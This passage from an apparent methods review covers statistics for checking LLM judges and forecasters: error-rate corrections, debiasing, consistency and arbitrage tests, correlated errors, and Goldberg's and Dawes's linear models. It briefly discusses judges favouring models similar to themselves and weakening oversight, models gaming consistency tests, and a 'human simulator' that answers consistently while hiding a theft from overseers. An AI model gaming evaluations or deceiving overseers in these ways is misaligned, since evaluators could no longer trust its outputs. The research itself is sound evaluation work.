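| Prediction-powered inference | 74% ± 2.6 | 61% |
| The same with the best λ | 74% ± 2.5 | 65% |
| Error-rate correction | 74% ± 4.0 | 50% |

Only the error-rate correction gets the new batch right. But on the old cases it is less precise than the expert labels alone, because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the example it is 0.56, so dividing by it nearly doubles every error in the numerator. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the precision advantage of PPI++ is largest when J is small.

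Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction works better than using the same labels for a purely human evaluation. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, both must be above about 85%, and a judge barely above that threshold helps only when about half the cases are good. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition for the correction to help, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

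### Certification and bounded error rates

Often an organisation only needs to know whether a failure rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit on the real failure rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 5% of good outputs. The judge would flag 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5% = 13.5% of outputs from a system exactly at the limit, so the limit on the reported rate is 13.5%.

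The test then subtracts a margin for sampling error, including the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If those rates come from 400 expert labels, 20 of them failures, and the judge rates 10,000 further outputs, the margin is about 2.1 points, so the system passes if the judge flags fewer than 11.4%. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of passing a system at or above the limit is at most 5%, plus an approximation error that shrinks as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation may be poor when there are very few labels or failures are rare.

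Using the judge can make the test less powerful. For a system that fails 5% of the time, their formula implies that the judge in this example makes the test weaker than one that uses the 400 labels alone. If the judge's false alarm rate were 1% instead of 5%, it would make the test more powerful. In their experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference were usually more powerful than the error-rate test. The main advantage of the error-rate test is that it shows how the judge fails. If the tester uses those results to choose between judges, the final test needs fresh labels or a correction for the extra comparisons.

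*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the judge's true and false positive rates, choosing the values that best explain both the expert labels and the judge's ratings. It restricts the judge's error rates to intervals calculated from the expert labels, by default 75% credible intervals. This prevents a few unrepresentative labels from pushing the estimates to implausible values.

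This approach introduces some bias and has no guarantee like the 5% limit on false certification. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case where the tester fixes the judge's error rates in advance. If the fixed values are wrong, the bias persists however many labels the tester collects. When failures are rare, errors in the false positive rate matter most. With a true failure rate of 5%, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate biases the result 19 times as much as the same error in the true positive rate.

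On two real datasets, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the best methods that treat all cases alike. A version that estimates one error rate for cases where the judge is more confident and another for cases where it is less confident lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

### When the error rates change

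Both methods assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the labeled cases as on the rest. In the example with 200 labels, suppose q₀ is 61.5% on the labeled cases but 50% on a new batch, of which the expert would still approve 74%. The judge now approves 83%, three points more than before, and the corrected estimate is 79%, five points too high. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies such changes.

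Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger errors when comparing two AI models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but one judge, Mistral Large, gave it a raw score 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38).

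Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, got the direction right, putting Gemma 15 points ahead, but its interval of 6 to 24 points still excluded the true difference.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same error rates across models, but sharing them can still mislead when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models were almost equally accurate and no judge's J differed detectably between them. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, depending on the judge, and the confidence intervals excluded zero.

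*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a judge's error rates can change even if the questions stay the same, because a new system may answer in a style that the judge overrates. It proposes having experts label some of the new system's answers to check whether the corrected judge scores are right on average. If they are not, the tester should recalibrate or decline to report a figure.

A tester with expert labels for a random sample of the new cases can use prediction-powered inference, which makes no assumption about the judge's error rates. The error-rate correction is more useful when new labels are unavailable and there is good reason to think the judge's error rates have not changed. That assumption would be hard to justify if, for example, a hospital had changed its scanner.

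### Biases that ratings alone cannot reveal

A tester might hope to avoid expert labels by removing a judge's known biases directly. LLM judges often prefer longer answers, for example, so a statistician might estimate this preference from the judge's own verdicts and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the verdicts do not contain the necessary information. They use a standard model of pairwise comparisons:

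log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = (θ_A − θ_B) + c(x_A − x_B) + κ

θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Suppose the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 88% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2. The elaborate answer may be better by 2 with no bias, or the answers may be equally good and the bias 2. Raising c by any amount and lowering the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

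Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts, and every value of c fitted equally well. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Software that reports a "debiased" score therefore has to rely on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length.

Where that assumption is false, the correction makes results worse. In SummEval, human raters tend to give longer summaries higher scores. With the length correction, the method identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. On Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers, the share fell from 58% to 52%. This is weaker evidence of harm, because Nectar's reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which ranks detailed answers higher.

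Xu and colleagues corrected for length and formatting when using GPT-4o-mini as a judge on one part of LLMBar, whose designers made the worse answers superficially attractive. The correction raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%. But they fitted it using the human labels, so the result confirms that the judge's preference for length was misleading there without showing that anyone could have discovered this from the judge's verdicts alone.

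The tester can get the missing information by changing what the judge compares. If the judge sees a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, the quality terms cancel and its preference gives c. Swapping the order of the answers gives κ in the same way. A hospital has a similar problem if its model flags more X-rays from one scanner than from another, because that scanner's patients may be sicker or the model may misread its images. Images of the same patients from both scanners would help the hospital distinguish between these explanations.

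Where such pairs are impossible, Xu and colleagues suggest testing the correction on a few trusted labels and using it only if the corrected scores agree with those labels at least as well as the raw scores do. With ten or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials for each sample size. However, the trials reused only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. The rule also missed many helpful corrections, applying them only 59% of the time even with 40 labels.

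### Choosing which cases to label

Prediction-powered inference uses model ratings after the experts have finished labeling. Metric Match, a method from Unell and colleagues, uses them beforehand to choose which cases the experts label. It picks a sample on which the judge's agreement with other models looks typical. On average, it needed about a third fewer labels than random sampling to estimate the judge's correlation with human scores equally accurately. In a medical dataset, 25 labels chosen this way were as useful as 50 chosen at random. At five minutes a label and $500 an hour, a rate for expert oncologists, that saves about $1,040.

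These figures are averages over many repetitions, but a tester normally draws only one sample. In single trials, Metric Match came closer to the truth than random sampling 54% of the time. Its advantage was largest with five labels, when it was closer in 57% to 64% of trials, depending on the measure of correlation. With 50 labels, random sampling was closer slightly more often on two of the four measures.

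## Testing whether the model's judgments are consistent

A consistency test requires no expert labels, unlike audits and statistical corrections, which require at least a few. If the model's answers to related cases break a rule that correct answers would have to satisfy, at least one of the answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Suppose a hospital submits 1,000 X-rays to its model twice, the second time slightly brightened, and gets different verdicts on 60 of them. The same X-ray cannot be both normal and abnormal, so exactly one verdict in each of those 60 pairs is wrong. That means at least 60 of the 2,000 verdicts, or 3%, are wrong. The test gives no useful upper limit on the error rate, because the model could be wrong both times on the other 940 X-rays.

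A contradiction is evidence against the model's validity but not necessarily against its fidelity. Experts also contradict themselves, as the archivist Christman did when he rejudged his emails, so a model that perfectly imitated an inconsistent expert would fail the test.

### Chess, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed consistency tests for models that may be better than any available expert, as chess programs already were. No human can reliably correct a top program's evaluation of a position, but a beginner knows that rotating a board without pawns does not change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on hundreds of thousands of positions, and language models on forecasts and bail decisions.

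| Model | Rule | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Leela | Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns does not change its evaluation | 0.6% |
| Leela | Playing the recommended move does not change the evaluation | 0.2% |
| Leela | Playing the only legal move does not change the evaluation | 0.05% |
| GPT-4 | The chances of an event and its negation add up to 100% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 12.5% |
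| GPT-4 | Forecasts of a record or running total move in one direction over time | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 | Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | A worse criminal record does not turn a refusal of bail into an approval | 5% |

The chess figures include only changes of more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and the forecasting figures include only violations of more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bail figure is 78 of 1,560 suspects. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large rewording violations.

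The rates also depend on how the tester chooses the cases. In chess, an algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. In human rights cases, rewording a random fact seldom changed another model's verdict, but when the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. A rate from a targeted search shows that a weakness exists but doesn't measure how often it would matter in ordinary use.

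### The arbitrage measure

Some contradictions are worse than others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) measures how bad a contradiction is by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictory forecasts.

Suppose a model gives both an event and its negation a 60% chance, and will trade at those prices. A trader can sell the model two contracts for $0.60 each, one that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the trader collects $1.20, owes $1, and keeps $0.20 whatever happens. If the two chances added up to less than 100%, the trader could profit by buying both contracts instead.

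At fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so Paleka and colleagues assume a market whose prices move with each trade. If the model gives the event a probability p and its negation a probability q, the largest guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 60% and 60%, this is about 0.04. For 50% and 60%, it is 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a violation. The pair 89% and 1% also misses 100% by ten points, but its value is nearly 0.06. It is higher because a forecast of 89% implies an 11% chance of the negation, 11 times the stated 1%.

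To build their test, they collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, and the researchers knew the outcomes. GPT-4o then wrote related questions to form sets that must obey one of ten rules. From "Will A happen?" and "Will B happen?", for instance, it can write "Will both happen?" and "If A happens, will B?" The conditional rule is then

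P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

A model that gives A a 50% chance, and B a 40% chance if A happens, must give both together 20%.

Combining questions at random would produce absurd ones, such as whether a rocket company will reach some value if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows. A language model therefore scored 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each rule. Another check rejected sets whose questions did not have the intended logical relation. The model under test answered each question without seeing the others in the set. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, violated the negation rule on more than half of the pairs.

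### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Because the outcomes were known, Paleka and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Across about a dozen forecasting systems, the correlation between the average arbitrage profit and the Brier score was 0.62 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from the news. A second measure, which compares each contradiction with the noise expected from random sampling, correlated more strongly with the Brier score, at 0.85 and 0.66.

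Some rules predicted accuracy much better than others. For the conditional rule, the correlations between arbitrage profit and Brier score were 0.92 and 0.71. For negation they were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the systems that handled negation more consistently tended to be less accurate. Some of the overall relationship also reflects general ability. The models' error rates on college exam questions correlated 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the figures for arbitrage profit.

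These correlations are across systems, so they may help a tester choose a forecaster, but they don't show that any particular forecast is right. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028, which anyone can use now to measure a model's consistency. Testers can't check whether consistency predicts accuracy that far ahead until the outcomes are known.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a stronger relationship between consistency and accuracy among 15 newer models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. They asked each model for the chances of 14 overlapping events, such as a share price rising by less than one standard deviation the next day. They then calculated the most profitable combination of bets across all 14, which can expose contradictions that don't appear in any single pair of forecasts. The guaranteed profit per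 dollar of contracts ranged from $0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to $0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. By this measure, giving 60% to both an event and its opposite would yield $0.10.

However, of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency but only 32 differed clearly in accuracy. The consistency scores also depended on the prompt, and irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

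How consistent a model appears also depends on which rules are tested. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simpler measures, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply others. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone who is not a Democrat would.

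One way to remove a contradiction is to replace the forecasts with the nearest consistent ones. If a model gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't, both forecasts become 50%. Whether or not the event happens, the average squared error falls slightly, from (0.4² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.26 to 0.25, but one of the two forecasts always gets worse.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared this repair with two others on a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent ones removed every violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model to make the forecasts consistent also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Their own method trains a small model, partly on past outcomes, to reconcile the forecasts by examining the reasoning behind each one.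 It removed the least inconsistency of the three (82% to 90%) but improved the Brier score the most (9.3%).

### Repeated, swapped and reworded cases

The simplest consistency test for an LLM judge is to ask it for the same rating again. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each with identical instructions and measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement. When the models checked summaries for factual errors, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench's comparisons of chatbot conversations, no model's alpha exceeded 0.56. Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of the comparisons.

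Setting a model to always give its most likely answer makes it perfectly repeatable, but it did not make these judges more accurate. On the factual-error task, Qwen3's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad summaries) was 79.4% for a single random run, 79.2% when it always gave its most likely answer, and 80.6% for a majority vote of three random runs. The other two models showed the same pattern.

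Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps when a judge usually gives the right verdict. If it gives its usual verdict 80% of the time, a majority of three runs will match that verdict about 90% of the time, and a majority of 11 runs about 99%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, on average across 29 tasks, 11 runs were enough for the majority to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. But if the usual verdict is wrong, adding runs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

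Repeating a comparison also does not reveal systematic bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order of the answers would reveal that preference. Judges tend to be less stable under both tests when the material is difficult. Norman and colleagues found that the median rate of changed verdicts after a swap rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench.

Another test is whether a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scores judges on this rule and on the stability of their verdicts on each pair, without human labels. It reports that the scores correlate highly with results on two labeled benchmarks. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that paraphrases and reformats answers, which should leave a judge's grade unchanged. The software also alters answers so that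 the correct grade changes, which catches a judge that gives everything the same grade.

### Agreement between models

A tester can also compare several models on the same case. If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one answer must be wrong, just as when a single model contradicts itself. Many testers treat agreement as evidence that the models are right, but that is a weaker inference.

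Some evidence for this comes from *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024), in which language models repeated ten rating tasks that people had already done, such as judging whether a summary of a piece of code was accurate. The more the three best models agreed with each other on a task, the more they tended to agree with people (rank correlation 0.65). The table shows average Krippendorff's alpha for five of the ten tasks.

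| Task | Between models | Model and human | Between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Is the code summary accurate? | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Is the code summary concise? | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Does the sentence express a cause? | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Did the change fix the warning? | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model can replace one of the human raters if agreement between models exceeds 0.5. The last task shows the value of this check. People agreed closely on it, but the models disagreed with each other, and this disagreement was a correct sign that they could not do the task. High agreement between models is less informative. Among the eight tasks above 0.5, the rank correlation falls to about 0.4 (calculated from the published averages), and the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.21 to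 0.77. The ten tasks also come from only five datasets, so they are not ten independent tests.

Models can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them.

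Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same errors. For example, two models might each be right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong answers at random, they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so an answer they agreed on would be right about 98% of the time. If they were instead both wrong on 12% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they would both be right on 72% and give the same wrong answer on 7.2%, so an answer they agreed on would be right about 91% of the time.

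*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that LLM judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues found a related bias. Grading models against a judge model's answers instead of the correct ones overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because an error that both made counted as correct.

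Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges would give as precise an average as a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five small open models, each used with two different prompts, gave ten verdicts per case. The correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.21, so the ten verdicts were equivalent to those of about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

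Choosing models from different companies made little difference to these correlations. Mixing strong and weak models reduced them more, and a panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of cases, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so its greater independence did not make up for the weaker judges.

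Using a different type of software may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with two commercial models built for making decisions. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels and made many of the same errors.

### Ranking models without labels

A tester who only wants to find the best of several AI models may not need to know how accurate each one is. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows when LLM judges' ratings are enough to rank models correctly without any expert labels.

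A judge that marks each answer right or wrong can rank models correctly even if it is a poor judge. Suppose it approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time has an approval rate of 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%, and one that is right 50% of the time has a rate of 65%. The tester cannot recover the true accuracies of 70% and 50% without knowing the judge's error rates, but the ranking is correct as long as the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones and its error rates are the same for every model.

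With three or more possible scores, those conditions are no longer enough. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, judge's scores | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Model B, judge's scores | 40 | 24 | 36 | 1.96 |
| Model A, if the judge is too generous | 20 | 80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Model B, if the judge is too generous | 40 | 32 | 28 | 1.88 |

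If the judge is always right, A is better. But if it gives a 3 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2, the true scores are those in the last two rows, and B is better. Both explanations fit the judge's scores perfectly, so collecting more of its scores would not show which is correct.

Vossler and colleagues therefore combine the scores with explicit assumptions about the judges and check how much the ranking changes under different assumptions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, their rankings of 19 models correlated at 0.82 with the true ranking, compared with 0.72 for averaging the judges' scores. On two other sets, their method gave almost no improvement over averaging. On the mathematics set Omni-MATH, which uses three scores, the 95% intervals for the models' ranks contained the true rank only 56% of the time under the strictest assumptions. This rose to 90% when the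 researchers allowed the judges' behaviour to vary much more between models.

The assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every model is often doubtful, as in Fiedler's biology example. Judges also tend to favour models similar to themselves, which violates the assumption.

### Consistent but wrong answers

Correct answers are always consistent, but a model can also be consistent and wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten consistency rules used by Paleka and colleagues, including those for negation and rewording. It fails the conditional rule, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. It also fails two other rules that involve adding or multiplying probabilities. On the news questions, arbitrage profits for these three rules correlated best with accuracy, at 0.63 to 0.75. A tester should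 therefore prefer rules that a constant answer would break.

Training a model to pass a consistency test can also make the test useless as a sign of accuracy. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues automatically adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove violations of a chosen consistency rule. The forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

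In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on real outcomes reduced its arbitrage violations by 15% overall, but violations involving negation grew by 46%.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to score well on consistency without becoming more accurate. But they expect it would be difficult to satisfy many different rules without a coherent picture of the world. Testers can make the test harder to game by choosing rules at random or having another model search for questions likely to produce contradictions. They could also keep some rules out of training, which would serve the same purpose as a held-out test.

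A coherent picture of the world can still be false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150%. It would never contradict itself, but outcomes would soon prove it wrong. The human simulator in the vault example is harder to catch. After the thief's swap, it could answer that the diamond is safe, that nobody has stolen it and that the vault is not empty. Those answers are consistent with each other and with everything a person can see on the camera. Rewording the questions or adding more would not reveal the theft, because the answers would all describe a world in which it never happened.

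## Models of clinicians and fund managers tested against outcomes

A consistency test can identify a bad model, but it cannot show whether a model judges better or worse than the expert it imitates. Testing that requires the model's judgment, the expert's judgment and the outcome for the same cases. Psychologists have collected such cases for decades and have usually found that a simple model of an expert predicts outcomes slightly better than the expert does. But in a 2026 study of mutual fund managers, those whose trades were hardest to predict earned the highest returns, so a model that reproduced only the predictable trades might miss the most valuable ones.

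### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) considered decisions whose outcomes nobody records reliably. In one example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre judges from a telephone interview how likely a caller is to attempt suicide. The centre only occasionally learns what happened to a caller, so it cannot fit a formula to outcomes. Goldberg proposed fitting one to the psychologist's own judgments and using it in the psychologist's place. Researchers call this "bootstrapping", but it is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name. The formula adds no knowledge of outcomes, but it always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a person's answers vary with tiredness, boredom and distraction.

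To test the proposal on a task with known answers, Goldberg used data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven US hospitals and clinics. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated each patient on an 11-point scale from least to most psychotic, based on a profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The reference standard was the patient's diagnosis as either psychotic (out of touch with reality) or neurotic (disturbed but in touch with reality), which was itself an expert judgment.

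Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, weighting the 11 scores so that their weighted sum came as close as possible to those ratings. Clinicians believed that the pattern among the scores mattered more than any single score, which would make a weighted sum a poor substitute for their judgment.

### The lens model equation

An equation from 1964, known as the lens model equation, shows when such a model will beat its judge. Let J be the judge's rating and T the truth, both scaled to have a variance of 1. Regressing each of them on the same scores gives:

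T = P + u

J = M + v

P is the best weighted sum for predicting the truth, and M is the model of the judge. The remainders u and v are what the weighted sums leave out. Regression makes both remainders uncorrelated with every score, so neither is correlated with M or P. The covariance of J and T is therefore the covariance of M and P plus the covariance of u and v.

Let Rₑ be the correlation between P and T, and Rₛ the correlation between M and J. Then P and M have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, while u and v have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). If G is the correlation between M and P, and C is the correlation between u and v, then:

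judge's validity = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Validity here is a correlation with the truth instead of a share of correct verdicts, and Rₛ is the model's fidelity on the same kind of scale. The model's covariance with the truth is G × Rₑ × Rₛ, and dividing by its standard deviation, Rₛ, gives:

model's validity = G × Rₑ

The model therefore beats the judge when:

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) > C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

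The left side is the accuracy the judge would lose by departing from the model if those departures were pure noise. The right side is the accuracy the judge gains if the departures reflect something about the truth that a weighted sum misses.

The averages for the 29 psychologists were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The model's validity is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologists' validity is 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.29, which differs slightly from the published average of 0.28 because the inputs are rounded averages. With the other figures unchanged, C would need to be about 0.13 for the psychologists to match the model.

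The model of a typical psychologist missed about 41% of the variation in the psychologist's ratings (1 − 0.77²), and that part correlated only 0.07 with the diagnoses. Most of what the model missed was therefore irrelevant to the diagnosis, but a tester who knew only the fidelity of 0.77 might have assumed that it had lost a good deal of expertise.

The models did better on average than the psychologists in five of the seven hospital samples. But in one sample of 181 patients, C was 0.19, and the psychologists had a validity of 0.20, compared with 0.13 for their models. About half of the psychologists' validity there came from what the models left out. This was the largest of three samples that Goldberg marks as uncontaminated, presumably because the staff who made those diagnoses had not relied on the same questionnaire. Across those three samples, weighted by number of patients, the psychologists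 did slightly better than their models. If the staff at the other hospitals did rely on the questionnaire, their diagnoses may have followed its scores in a simple way, which would favour a weighted sum.

### New patients and averaged ratings

When Goldberg fitted and tested the models on the same 861 patients, 25 of the 29 models (86%) were more accurate than their judges. In practice, a model would have to rate patients its judge had never seen, so he then fitted each model to a tenth of the profiles, tested it on the remaining 775 or so, and averaged the results over all ten tenths. This time, 21 of the 29 models (72%) were more accurate. The differences were small, from 0.06 in the model's favour to 0.02 in the judge's. A psychologist could have rated 86 patients and used the model for the rest, usually with no loss of accuracy.

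Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical one. The average rating had a validity of 0.35, and a model of it had 0.33. Modelling the average did not help because averaging had already removed much of the noise. Rₛ rose to 0.89 and C rose to 0.13, so less of the variation the model missed was random.

A model of the panel's average rating could still be useful, because 29 psychologists cannot rate every patient. When fitted to the average ratings of 86 patients, the model scored only 0.02 below the full panel on new patients and well above the typical psychologist.

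Modelling only the best psychologist would have been even better. The individual psychologists' validity ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, and the best model reached 0.43. But Goldberg found no dependable way to identify the best psychologist without outcomes. A psychologist's agreement with the panel was not a reliable guide, and how closely a linear model fitted a psychologist was unrelated to that psychologist's accuracy.

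### Weights drawn at random

Goldberg argued that psychologists have a partly sound strategy but apply it erratically, and that the model keeps the strategy and removes the erratic part. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the same research institute, had given much the same explanation in 1971, but he withdrew it a year later and wrote that he had been wrong.

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes what changed his mind. He had an assistant build 10,000 linear models for each dataset, with random weights but the correct signs, so that a better exam score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table shows the average correlation with the outcome. The method in the last column requires known outcomes, and its weights come from different cases than the ones it predicts.

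| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, predicted by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
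| Value of ellipses under a rule set by experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges on every task. They also beat the models of the judges on three of the five tasks, although Dawes writes as if they did so on all five. Equal weights beat the models of the judges on all five. On three tasks they also beat the weights fitted to outcomes, which Dawes attributes to having too few cases to estimate those weights well.

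Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same scores tend to give similar results. In Dawes's example with four unrelated scores, the correct formula gives the first and third twice as much weight as the other two, and a mistaken formula does the reverse. The two totals still correlate at 0.80, and they would correlate more closely if the scores tended to rise and fall together, as exam results and grades do.

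A model can therefore beat its expert without having captured the expert's skill. In these tasks, people helped mostly by choosing the right scores and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. A simple check is to compare the imitation model with one that weights every score equally. On Goldberg's data, the model that copied the psychologists' weights had a validity of 0.31, compared with 0.34 for the equal-weight model.

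### Results across other tasks

Goldberg reasoned that if models beat judges where outcomes are known, they probably also do so where outcomes are unknown. Whether this inference holds depends on how much the result varies from task to task. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. On average, the model's correlation with the outcome was 0.07 higher than the judge's. They report that the model beat the judge in 42 of the 52 tasks, but the gains they list are above zero in only 35 and round to zero in six more.

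The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, the same as in Goldberg's study. The 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the pooled data do not rule out a small loss. A second analysis, which corrected for measurement error, showed a larger gain for experts than for novices, so it is unclear who benefits more.

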